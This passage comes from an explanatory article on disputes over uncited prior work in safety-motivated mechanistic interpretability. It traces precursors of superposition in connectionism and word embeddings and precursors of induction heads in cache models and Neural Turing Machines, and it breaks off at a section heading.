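# Accusations of rediscovery and uncited prior work in safety-motivated interpretability

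## The two research communities and what the accusations allege

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks learn and how they turn inputs into outputs. Two groups of researchers have applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One belongs to natural language processing (NLP), the academic field that builds and studies software for human language. The other, the safety community, formed around concern about the risks of advanced AI, and for years it published mainly on its own websites and forums. Since about 2022, researchers mostly from NLP have accused the safety community of repeating already published results, giving old ideas new names, and failing to cite the people who had them first.

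The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) summarizes the dispute. NLP researchers objected that the newcomers were "rediscovering" methods NLP had already adopted and refined, and the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations of mechanisms gave deeper insight into models. Both claims can be true of the same paper, so the general dispute is usually hard to resolve without examining particular papers.

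### NLP interpretability

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey by members of both communities, traces the practice of looking inside neural networks back to the 1980s and earlier. NLP interpretability, as a tradition with its own papers and meetings, dates from about 2016. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the two communities, places the first focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural models at that time. Those analyses mostly concerned recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. A typical question was whether a network trained only to predict the next word had learned some grammar.

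The field's own workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in the autumn of 2018 alongside EMNLP, a large NLP conference. Its organisers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), reported in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* that it received 75 submissions and that more than 600 conference attendees signed up. Some contributors altered a network's input and measured the effect on its performance, others tried to decode linguistic information from its internal states, and others built networks that were easier to understand in the first place. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body, added an interpretability and analysis track to its annual conference. The workshop has met every year since 2018, and its ninth edition is scheduled for October 2026 in Budapest (BlackboxNLP, 2026). Work in this tradition therefore mostly appeared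 as peer-reviewed papers in proceedings that anyone can search.

### Safety-motivated interpretability

The other community started in computer vision. In March 2020 a team at OpenAI published the essay *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) in *Distill*, an online journal known for interactive articles. The team proposed studying an image-recognition network almost as a biologist studies tissue, one neuron and one connection at a time. They showed, for instance, how the network builds a detector for curves out of simpler detectors for lines and smaller curves. They called such a set of connected parts a circuit, and the series of articles that followed became the Circuits thread.

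Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Chris Olah, the essay's first author, with coining the term "mechanistic interpretability". Olah has said that its purpose was to set circuit analysis apart from saliency maps, so it was not aimed at NLP research. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output, were the dominant method in vision at the time.

The Circuits thread ran until April 2021. Some of its researchers moved to Anthropic, an AI company, and turned to language models. In December, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) opened a successor series on its own website with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They gave safety as their reason. Developers keep discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour in models years after training them, they wrote, and understanding the models' internal computations might explain such problems or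 even anticipate them. They compared the task to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code.

From that point, both communities were studying the same kind of system. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the circuits approach was a real departure in vision, but that in language its goals and methods continued what NLP researchers were already doing.

Many of the safety-motivated researchers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning altogether. The argument that language models could threaten human existence had often drawn them in. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. The Alignment Forum launched on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, at almost the same time as the first BlackboxNLP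 workshop. An early introduction on the Alignment Forum put its membership at about 50 to 100 people, drawn from safety groups and laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI. Only members could post or comment there, though outsiders could start on LessWrong, and the organisers did not intend membership to grow quickly. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first conference paper whose authors called it mechanistic interpretability to 2023.

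Researchers still publish informally. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. This makes it harder to say what standard of citation is fair, because nobody expects a bibliography from a colleague thinking aloud, but other researchers do build on such posts. When BlackboxNLP (2026) invited researchers to re-test published interpretability findings, its announcement listed LessWrong posts alongside conference papers as prior work.

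### What "mechanistic interpretability" refers to

The term "mechanistic interpretability" also causes confusion. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings in use. The strictest covers research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, usually by changing an internal state and observing what happens to the output. A broader technical meaning includes any description of a model's internals. The term can also refer to whatever the safety-motivated community produces or, more recently, to interpretability as a whole.

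Whether an accusation is true can depend on which meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" the speaker intends. "Mechanistic interpretability ignored earlier work" is a claim about certain authors if the speaker means the community. The claim makes little sense under either technical meaning, since much of the supposedly ignored work then counts as mechanistic interpretability too. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, explicitly adopt a wide usage that includes earlier and parallel research in NLP and vision. NLP researchers have also taken up the label. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2025), for example, lists mechanistic interpretability among its topics.

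Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to communities by their lead authors' background. A paper belongs to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the associated AI safety world, and to NLP interpretability if they have close ties to the ACL community. This is workable, but two papers with identical methods can be assigned to different communities, and some people are hard to place, more of them every year. Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the NLP side, so their history is partly one side's account, though it is generous to the newcomers in places.

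### The technical vocabulary

A neural network converts its input into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. The numbers are activations, and a full list is an activation vector. A neuron is a unit that computes one of the numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps an activation vector for every token in the text. Each layer adds its results to that vector instead of replacing it:

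h_new = h_old + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP)

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a block of neurons that processes each token's vector separately. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Olah and colleagues found many neurons that correspond to one recognisable feature, but also some that do not, which they called polysemantic. One of these responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Partly because of polysemantic neurons, researchers often look for features in weighted combinations of neurons, called directions.

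For example, if a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 4, the direction (0.6, 0.8) is present with strength 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The direction (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to it, has strength 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. A single neuron corresponds to the direction (1, 0) or (0, 1). Real models have thousands of dimensions, but the calculation is the same. Whether features really are directions is an open question. Barez and colleagues regard the idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples.

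"Feature" also has two easily confused senses. Williams and colleagues point out that it sometimes means the thing in the world (a curve, a positive sentiment) and sometimes the part of the network that represents it (a neuron or a direction). This matters in arguments about priority because if an older paper showed that a network represents negation somewhere, and a newer one identifies the direction that does it, both sets of authors may write that they found "a negation feature".

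An attention head is the component that moves information between tokens. For each token, it gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to one, and then copies across a mixture of information in those proportions. If x_j is the vector of token j and A_ij the weight that token i gives it, the head adds

W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

to the vector of token i. The matrices W_V and W_O, which the model learns in training, determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from and what it copies are separable questions. A layer contains many heads working in parallel.

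Probing is the method most closely associated with NLP interpretability. A researcher records a network's activations on many sentences and trains a small classifier to predict some property from them, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information in some form. Alishahi and colleagues give the example of a study by Giulianelli and co-workers, which won the best paper award at the 2018 workshop. Giulianelli and co-workers used a classifier to read the subject's grammatical number from a language model's internal states. They then used the classifier's mistakes to nudge those states towards the right answer, and the model got better at predicting words. This goes further than ordinary probing, which shows that information is present but not whether the model uses it.

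A well-known problem with probing is that a classifier can score well on a network that has learned nothing. At the same workshop, Zhang and Bowman reported that classifiers could identify parts of speech quite accurately from recurrent networks with random, untrained weights. The untrained states still carried the identity of nearby words, and the classifier could learn the rest itself. A high score on a trained network therefore means little unless it is compared with the score on an untrained one.

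### Four kinds of charge

The complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected from social media use phrases like "not new", "reinvent" and "rediscover" almost interchangeably. They mix at least four different charges, each of which needs different evidence. The examples that follow are invented.

The mildest accusation is that a citation is missing. Suppose a forum post reports that a language model stores cooking times along one direction, but doesn't cite a workshop paper that reported the same thing for recipe texts five years earlier. Comparing the post's references with the older literature is enough to show the omission, but not whether the writers had never seen the workshop paper, had forgotten it, or chose to leave it out.

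An accusation of renaming alleges that researchers gave a new name to something that already had one, as when a team announces that it has found "echo neurons" that are exactly what the literature has for years called repetition detectors. The critic has to show that the two terms refer to the same thing, not just to similar things. NLP researchers have also used multiple names for the same thing. Alishahi and colleagues list four names for probing that were in use within NLP by 2018: auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing and decoding.

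A more serious charge is that earlier work disproves a claim of novelty, as when an abstract claims the first evidence that language models represent the days of the week as a circle, but a conference paper published six years earlier already contains that evidence. This charge depends largely on the later paper's wording, because it applies only if the paper claimed to be first. Olah and colleagues wrote that their claims "aren't totally novel". Elhage and colleagues disclaimed novelty for their conceptual points and added that many were already present in other papers, though they did not name those papers in that sentence. Such a disclaimer answers the charge of false novelty, but a paper that includes one can still be criticized for not citing earlier work.

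The remaining charge is that overlooking earlier work made the results less reliable. Suppose a team reports that a probe detects sarcasm with 90 percent accuracy but never tests the probe on an untrained network, although earlier papers had warned that probes on untrained networks can score almost as well. Adding the missing citation would not fix this, because the experiment may not support its conclusion. If this charge holds, I think it is the most serious of the four.

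### Questions to put to each case

Four questions help to keep the charges apart when a particular paper is under suspicion.

Any account of what earlier researchers had shown has to specify the kind of network, the method and the strength of the conclusion. Almost any result has a precedent if it is described vaguely enough ("networks store information across many neurons"), but requiring a match in every detail would rule out nearly all precedents. Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between showing that an intervention changes a model's behaviour and showing precisely which mechanism produces that behaviour, which is a much stronger claim. An older paper that showed only the behavioural change therefore does not pre-empt a newer one that identifies the mechanism.

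Abstracts, blog summaries and social media discussion often claim more than the body of the later paper does, and it seems fair to hold authors mainly to what they themselves wrote.

To judge an accusation of uncited prior work, a reader needs to know what the paper cited, and where, how and when. A reader learns much less from a passing mention in a list of twenty names than from a paragraph that explains what the earlier authors found. The date matters because authors can add references to an online article after critics have complained.

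A paper accused of rediscovery may still add a new mechanism, a causal test of something previously only correlational, a demonstration in much larger models, or a clearer explanation. Barez and colleagues try to separate new methods from adaptations of older ideas to new settings. An adaptation can be valuable even when the idea is decades old.

Whether a paper cites the relevant prior work and whether its result is new are separate questions. A team that doesn't know the literature may still discover something new, despite the gap in its citations. Another team may cite every precursor and then repeat a known experiment on a slightly newer model. Rediscovery in the strict sense requires both that the result was already published and that the later authors reached it without drawing on the earlier work, and a reference list alone can't establish either condition.

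## 1986 to 2018: Distributed representations in connectionism and word embeddings

Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is one of the ideas that critics say the safety community reinvented. Its possible precursors come mostly from connectionism, a research programme that flourished in the 1980s and modelled thought with networks of simple, neuron-like units instead of explicit symbols. Connectionists wanted to know how a limited number of units could represent many things. NLP researchers faced a similar question in the 2010s, when they began to represent words as vectors.

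### Sharing units among many items

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the definition that most later writers start from. A local representation gives each item its own unit, while a distributed representation uses a pattern over many units for each item, and each unit is part of the patterns for many items. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* uses the example of a big yellow Volkswagen. A network with one neuron per thing needs a neuron for that exact combination, and one then has to explain whether that neuron already existed or was created on the spot.

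The 1986 chapter contains two calculations that matter for the later dispute. One concerns precision. Suppose that a group of on/off units has to encode the position of a dot on a sheet of paper. If each unit covers its own small square, 100 units give a ten-by-ten grid, and doubling the precision takes four times as many units. Hinton and colleagues instead gave every unit a large circular zone that overlapped many others. A single active unit then gives only a vague idea of where the dot is, but the combination of active units is very specific, because it changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of any circle. Larger circles put more edges in the dot's path. With n units, zones of radius r and a space of k dimensions, the precision a follows

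a ∝ n · r^(k−1)

In a six-dimensional space, doubling the radius therefore makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as precise. They called this coarse coding and acknowledged its main limitation, that it is "only effective when the features that must be represented are relatively sparse". Several dots close together switch on overlapping sets of units, so many different arrangements of dots produce the same activity. Their rule of thumb was that a zone should be about as wide as the gap between dots present at the same time.

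The other calculation is closer to superposition, because it concerns separate items instead of positions on a continuous sheet. The network has to get from the spelling of a word to its meaning, which they treated as a set of semantic features. Each unit in the middle layer responds to any word in some set of w words, and sends input to every semantic feature that any of those words has. Each word activates u of these units. A semantic feature switches on only if all u of them send it input. The right features always pass this test. A wrong one passes only if, by bad luck, every active unit's set contains some other word that has it. If a fraction p of all words has the feature, the probability of that is

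f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

With p = 0.01, u = 100 and w = 200, there are two words per middle-layer unit, and f is about 0.0000005, or one in two million. With w = 400, there are four words per unit, and f rises to 0.16. So a layer can hold more items than it has units with almost no errors if features are rare enough, but errors rise quite suddenly when the layer is overloaded.

This is a strong but inexact precedent. The network in the calculation reads one word at a time, and the list of semantic features in each meaning has to be sparse. In the later account of superposition, several stored items may be active together, and it matters how often this happens.

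Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network of this type, with 20 words and 20 middle-layer units. It produced the right meaning 99.9 percent of the time. When they removed one middle unit, the network made a few more mistakes on several words rather than just one. It made 140 mistakes in 10,000 trials, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word. The training had clearly produced a distributed code. But the network had as many units as words, so it didn't have to store more items than it had dimensions, and the experiment doesn't test the prediction in the formula.

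### Adding patterns together

Distributed codes can become ambiguous when a network has to represent two things at once. Hinton and colleagues described a network with one group of units for a dot's horizontal position and another for its vertical position. Two dots activate two units in each group, but the activity doesn't indicate which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. This is called the binding problem. The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg used the term "superposition catastrophe" for the more general difficulty that two distributed patterns may be impossible to separate once they are superimposed.

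Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed a way round it. He treated a structure such as a string of letters as a set of roles (first position, second position) with a filler in each (the letters). Every role and every filler has its own vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, the network multiplies each number in f by each number in r, which gives a grid of products written f ⊗ r. The representation of the whole structure s is the sum of the grids:

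s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + ...

Smolensky called the addition step "pattern superposition, i.e. vector addition", and presented it as what connectionists had traditionally done.

Take the string "ab", with a = (1, 2), b = (3, 1), and the position vectors r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Written with a semicolon between rows, the grids are

a ⊗ r₁ = [1, 0; 2, 0]

b ⊗ r₂ = [1.8, 2.4; 0.6, 0.8]

s = [2.8, 2.4; 2.6, 0.8]

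Both letters now occupy the same four units. To recover the first letter, the network needs a vector whose product with r₁ is 1 and whose product with r₂ is 0. The vector (1, −0.75) has this property. Multiplying each row of s by it gives 2.8 − 1.8 = 1 and 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, which is exactly a. A cruder method uses r₁ itself, which gives (2.8, 2.6), or a plus 0.6 times b. The unwanted b is scaled by 0.6 because that is the overlap between the two position vectors, r₁ · r₂.

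Exact recovery requires linearly independent role vectors, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, and a space of N dimensions has room for at most N of those. Smolensky then considered what happens beyond that limit. He let the role vectors be random directions of length one, as many as anyone likes, and calculated the average overlap between two of them, ignoring its sign:

√(2 / (π(N − 1)))

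For N = 100 this is about 0.08. The total interference becomes as strong as the correct answer at about √(π(N − 1)/2) + 1 simultaneous bindings, which is 13 for N = 100 and 126 for N = 10,000. He considered this a very conservative estimate, since interference from different bindings partly cancels. There can be any number of possible roles, but only a limited number can be in use at once, and the readout gets gradually worse as that number grows.

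Mathematically, this is most of what superposition requires: more directions than dimensions, small overlaps between them, and few in use at once. But Smolensky was designing a code in which the modeller picks the vectors. His theorem covers what such a code can hold and does not predict what a network will learn on its own.

The grids also grow quickly. Binding two vectors of 100 numbers takes 10,000 units, and binding the result to a third such vector takes a million. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations avoid this by using circular convolution to fold the grid back into a vector of the original length. Pentti Kanerva worked with random strings of bits, typically 10,000 long, which stay the same length when bound or added. In both schemes the readout is noisy, so the system compares it with a list of known vectors and takes the closest.

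The main facts about this family of models were established by the time *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) analysed it. A network can add many symbols together in one vector with enough dimensions and still retrieve them individually, though crosstalk between them limits how many. "Superposition" was thus a standard technical term in this literature five years before the safety community's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). There it meant adding patterns together, whereas the later use refers to having more feature directions than dimensions. A network can do either without the other; adding two orthogonal vectors, for example, is superposition only in the older sense.

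### Thorpe's coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised a small example that shows the trade-offs clearly, and Olah (2023) later borrowed it in *Distributed Representations* to explain his own group's work. A few on/off neurons have to represent objects that come in four shapes and four colours, 16 objects in all. The codes below differ in what a linear readout can recover. A linear readout is one extra neuron that takes a fixed weighted sum of the activities and fires if the total exceeds a threshold.

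| Code | Neurons | What a linear readout can pick out | Red circle and blue square shown together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each coloured shape | 16 | Any object, and any set of objects | No ambiguity |
| One neuron for each colour and each shape | 8 | Any colour, shape or single object, but not every set | Same activity as a red square and a blue circle |
| A different on/off pattern for each object | 4 | Any single object; colours and shapes only if the patterns happen to suit | Looks like one object |

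With eight neurons, no readout can fire for red circles and blue squares but not for red squares and blue circles. Each pair of objects includes red, blue, circle and square once, so the readout's weights add up to the same total for both pairs. That total would have to be more than twice the threshold if the readout fired for both objects in the first pair, and at most twice the threshold if it fired for neither object in the second.

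The dense code with four neurons uses all 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Whether a colour can be read off depends on which object has which pattern. For example, the red circle could be 0000, the red square 1111, the blue circle 0011 and the blue square 1100. Whatever the weights, the two red objects again have the same combined total as the two blue ones, so no linear readout can separate red from blue. Every colour would be readable if two neurons encoded colour and the other two encoded shape, but that would be a return to encoding the two properties separately.

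Thorpe also described an intermediate code in which small groups of neurons jointly represent a feature. Neurons A and B together might mean green, and D and E together might mean square, while each neuron also helps to represent something else. Of his four codes, this one looks most like superposition as the circuits researchers later described it. In 1995 he wrote that nobody can interpret an individual unit of a distributed code without knowing the state of the other units. The later term "polysemantic neuron" describes much the same problem.

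Olah also uses the example to warn about probing. A linear classifier trained on the 16-neuron code would detect "red" perfectly by adding up the four neurons for red objects, but he argues that it would be wrong to conclude from this that the code has a feature for red.

### Van Gelder's definition

By the end of the 1980s connectionists were using "distributed" for several different things, and the philosopher Tim van Gelder looked for what they had in common. In his dissertation *Distributed Representation* (1989) he concluded that the essence of distribution is "semantic superposition", meaning that the same space represents many contents at once. He developed the argument in a 1991 chapter, which LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarizes. On this account, a representation is distributed when different items use the same resources, which can be a set of units or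 a set of connection weights that stores several associations. Using many units for one item is not enough, since a picture-like mental image also extends over many neurons and few people would call it distributed.

Van Gelder's definition of superposition is broader than the later concept of "more features than dimensions". Any network that represents three features with two neurons has to share neurons between features, so it meets his definition. But a network can also meet it without having more features than neurons. For example, two features along the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) share both neurons, yet a linear readout recovers each without interference. Neither the number of features relative to dimensions nor the interference that results when features outnumber dimensions is part of van Gelder's definition.

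Van Gelder allowed that superposition comes in degrees and depends on how one measures resources, which leaves room for such a count. Critics also objected that shared resources don't distinguish connectionism, because traditional semantic networks built from explicit symbols, as LibreTexts points out, reuse the same features to describe many concepts too. Van Gelder himself later became less certain, writing in an encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, that defining distribution by how items correspond to resources "may be misguided".

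Other writers used the same vocabulary. In *Superpositional connectionism*, Andy Clark (1993) described connectionism as concerned with whole systems in which multiple distributed representations are "created and superposed". In *Local versus distributed*, Spratling (2005) thought the standard terms described neural codes so poorly that the field needed a better taxonomy.

A charge of pure renaming is hard to prove because "distributed representation" never had one agreed meaning for the later term to match. It is easier to show that the later researchers reused a word that specialists had long applied to a closely related idea.

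### Sparse coding and disentanglement

None of the connectionist work so far offers a method for discovering an unknown set of features from data. Sparse coding does. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed it in 1996 and 1997 to explain why neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. They wrote each small patch of a photograph, x, as a weighted sum of elements d_j from a learned dictionary,

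x ≈ Σ_j a_j · d_j

and chose the elements and weights to make the error small while keeping most of the weights a_j at or near zero. The elements that came out looked like short edges, much as in the cortex. In the 1997 work the dictionary was "overcomplete", which means that it had more elements than the patches had dimensions. Without the sparsity condition such a dictionary would be useless, because there would be infinitely many ways to write every patch. With it, the method can in principle recover more features than dimensions. Olshausen and Field applied it to images, however, and not to the activations of a trained artificial network.

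Research on disentanglement started from a different assumption. In an influential 2013 review of representation learning, Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent argued that a good representation should separate the underlying factors that make data vary. For photographs of faces, these might be the person's identity, the angle of the head and the lighting. A change in the lighting should then alter only one part of the representation. Later researchers tried to train networks that have this property from the start.

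The difference lies in the number of factors. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post that compares the two problems, observes that disentanglement researchers almost always assume a small number of factors, generally far fewer than the model has dimensions. If that is right, the factors may be mixed across neurons, but there are enough dimensions to separate them completely by rotating the axes. No rotation can do that when there are more features than dimensions. The post describes its survey of this literature as shallow, so "almost always" is best read as an informed impression.

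### Directions and senses in word embeddings

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in the vocabulary one vector, usually with a few hundred numbers. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn the vectors from which words appear near each other in a large body of text. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that some directions in the space of these vectors have a recognisable meaning. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", and another direction leads from singular to plural. Nobody had designed these directions into the vectors. The result is important to the later dispute because it showed features as directions in trained vectors several years before the Circuits thread.

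Other NLP researchers tried to make the individual dimensions meaningful. In 2012, Brian Murphy and colleagues learned word vectors with mostly zero entries and no negative ones, so that each dimension tends to pick out a coherent group of words. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues used sparse coding to convert existing dense vectors into longer, mostly zero ones. In 2018, Anant Subramanian and colleagues introduced SPINE, which did this with a sparse autoencoder, the type of tool that safety-motivated researchers would apply to language models' activations from 2023. In tests with human judges, SPINE's dimensions were much easier to interpret than the original ones.

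In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) come closest to the later idea of superposition, and they use the same word. They studied how a word embedding table represents words with several unrelated meanings. "Tie", for example, can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match, but it has only one vector. They concluded that the different senses "reside in linear superposition" within that vector.

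They derived this from a simplified model of how text comes about. At each point in a text there is a hidden topic vector c, and a word w with vector v_w appears with a probability proportional to exp(c · v_w). Under this model, they proved, one can compute a word's vector approximately by averaging the vectors of the words that surround it and then applying a linear transformation A, which is the same for all words. Now suppose that "tie" occurs f₁ times as clothing and f₂ times as a drawn match. The average over all its contexts is the average over the clothing contexts and the average over the sports contexts, weighted by how frequent they are. Since A is linear, the weights carry over:

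v_tie ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v_clothing + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v_match

If 800 of 1,000 occurrences of "tie" refer to clothing and the other 200 to a drawn match, the word's vector should be about 0.8 times the clothing vector plus 0.2 times the match vector.

To test this, Arora and colleagues created words with two known senses. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single made-up word throughout the text, and trained a vector for it. With ten such pairs, the average cosine similarity between the GloVe vectors and the formula's predictions was 0.91, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, which affected about 90 percent of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77.

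They also tested real words by building a vector for each sense of a word from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, a dictionary database, and measuring how close the word's own vector lay to the space spanned by its sense vectors. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding method. In 300 dimensions, a random vector would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the span of three others. Real word vectors aren't random, so a stricter comparison would have used senses taken from unrelated words.

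The formula alone can't reveal what the senses are, since there are infinitely many ways to split one vector into a sum. Arora and colleagues therefore decomposed all the words together with sparse coding:

v_w = Σ_j α_(w,j) · d_j + error, with at most five nonzero weights α for each word

The embeddings had 300 dimensions and were trained on three billion tokens of Wikipedia. The dictionary had about 2,000 elements, which they called discourse atoms. One atom lay near "Instagram", "Twitter" and "Facebook", and another near "membrane", "mitochondria" and "cytosol". The five atoms for "tie" related to clothing, league seasons, scorelines, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera singer atom is presumably an error, and they acknowledged that the last one or two atoms were often wrong.

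They invented a "police lineup" to test the atoms directly. The program receives a word with several meanings and a list of 20 senses, each described by eight related words, and must pick the senses that belong to the word. Across 200 words, when the program picked four senses per word, 65 percent of its choices were right and it found 75 percent of the true senses. This was about as good as graduate students who were not native English speakers. On a standard benchmark for grouping uses of a word by sense, the method was competitive with earlier systems but did not beat all of them.

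The paper's citations contrast with the practices critics later complained about. Arora and colleagues named Mikolov's analogies and Faruqui's sparse vectors as their inspiration, credited sparse coding to Olshausen and Field, and acknowledged that Murphy's group had already used it to find coherent word clusters. They claimed novelty only for interpreting the results as atoms of discourse and using them to capture word senses.

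### What remained untested in trained networks

On its face, finding two thousand meaningful directions in 300 dimensions shows that a trained model represents more features than it has dimensions. The number calls for some caution, because sparse coding returns as many directions, or atoms, as the researcher asks for, whatever the data. Arora and colleagues supported their number by running the procedure repeatedly from different random starting points. A large share of the atoms came back almost unchanged, and merging the results of separate runs gave a dictionary of about the same size, which would be unlikely if the decomposition were arbitrary. They also discarded about 100 atoms that appeared to mean nothing.

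However, they studied a lookup table. The vector for "tie" is the same in every sentence, so there are no activations that change with the input and no later layers that have to use the features. They also didn't alter an atom's strength to see whether a model's predictions would change. They attributed the mixture to a word having several senses but only one vector. That explains why senses add up in a word's vector, but not why a hidden layer that could give each feature its own neuron might instead represent more features than it has neurons.

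Evidence from deeper networks was weaker. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single neurons in image-recognition networks were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. This is consistent with superposition, but also with a network that has fewer features than dimensions and whose features don't line up with the neurons.

In 2014, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a vocabulary of 30 words to see what kind of code they would learn, according to the online notes *Superposition Catastrophe*. Some units came to respond selectively to particular words when the networks had to hold several words at once and the overlapping patterns would have been ambiguous, but not when there was no risk of ambiguity. The need to avoid ambiguity thus pushed the networks away from sharing units, in the same conditions where Hinton and colleagues had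 expected shared codes to fail. The result may not be conclusive, since Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani describe the published tests of the superposition catastrophe in neural networks as partly contradictory.

None of these researchers ran the complementary experiment of training a network on features whose sparsity they controlled and recording when it began to store more features than it had dimensions.

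## 1990 to 2019: Copying from context in language models before induction heads

Language models often need to repeat something that appeared earlier in the text. If a news story introduces Elena Marsh and a later sentence begins with "Elena", the next word is probably "Marsh". In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic's researchers described attention heads that make such predictions and named them induction heads. After a sequence A B ... A, an induction head finds B, the token that followed the earlier A, and makes the model more likely to predict it again.

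The idea of copying from earlier text was by then about thirty years old, but in most of the earlier work engineers built copy mechanisms into their models. Such a mechanism shows that its designers understood a rule, but not that a network would learn the rule by itself. Showing that requires analysing trained models, and the most relevant analyses date from 2018 and 2019.

### Cache models

Early speech recognisers often had to choose between word strings that sounded alike, and they used a language model to decide which was more probable. This was usually an n-gram model, which predicts a word from the few words before it, using counts from a training corpus. The counts stay fixed after training, so a long talk about tigers doesn't make "tiger" any more probable.

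Kuhn's master's thesis, *A Cache-Based Natural Language Model for Speech Recognition* (1988), and an article of the same title by Kuhn and de Mori (1990) added a cache that tracks recently used words and raises their probability. Grave, Joulin and Usunier illustrate why this helps in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016). "Tiger" makes up 2.8 percent of the words on Wikipedia's page about tigers but only 0.0037 percent of Wikipedia as a whole, about 750 times less.

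A cache model mixes two probability distributions:

p(w) = g · p_vocab(w) + (1 − g) · p_copy(w)

Here p_vocab(w) is the ordinary model's probability for the word w, p_copy(w) is a probability based only on the recent text, and g, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each gets. In the simplest cache, p_copy(w) is the fraction of recent words that are w, so a word that appears 6 times in the last 200 words gets 0.03.

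Such a cache ignores the immediate context. After several mentions of Elena Marsh, "Marsh" becomes more likely everywhere, not just after "Elena". In 1991 Frederick Jelinek and colleagues extended the cache to sequences of up to three words, and Grave and colleagues note that this reduced recognition errors. This larger cache favours whatever followed the same words earlier in the text, so its inputs and outputs are roughly those of an induction head.

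### Learned lookup in Neural Turing Machines

An engineer writes the lookup rule for a cache, but Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, built a network that could learn one. They connected a neural network, the controller, to a memory with many slots. The controller can choose a slot by content, producing a vector called a key and focusing on the slots most similar to it. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) compares this to attention. The controller can also choose by location, shifting its focus to a neighbouring slot.

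One test of the Neural Turing Machine, associative recall, closely resembles the A B ... A problem. The network received a list of two to six random items of 18 bits each, then one of those items again as a query, and had to output the item that came next in the list. The Neural Turing Machine made almost no errors after about 30,000 training lists, while a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard recurrent network of the time, still made some after a million.

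Graves and colleagues then inspected the memory to see how the network did it. At the end of each item, the controller stored a compressed version of that item. When the query arrived, the controller computed the same compressed version again, found the matching slot by content, and shifted by one to read out the next item. The researchers had built in lookup by content and shifting, but the network learned to combine them. They did not test this explanation by disabling any part of the network, and the items were random bits rather than words.

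In another task, the network had to predict the next bit in sequences of 200. Each sequence had its own randomly chosen probabilities for what follows each pattern of five bits. The best possible predictor counts how often 1 and 0 have followed the current pattern so far in the sequence, and calculates

P(1) = (N₁ + ½) / (N₁ + N₀ + 1)

If a pattern has occurred four times, and a 1 followed three times, this gives 3.5 / 5 = 0.7. The network came close to the optimum but did not reach it. It returned to the same memory slot when a pattern recurred, apparently updating its counts.

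### Pointer networks and CopyNet

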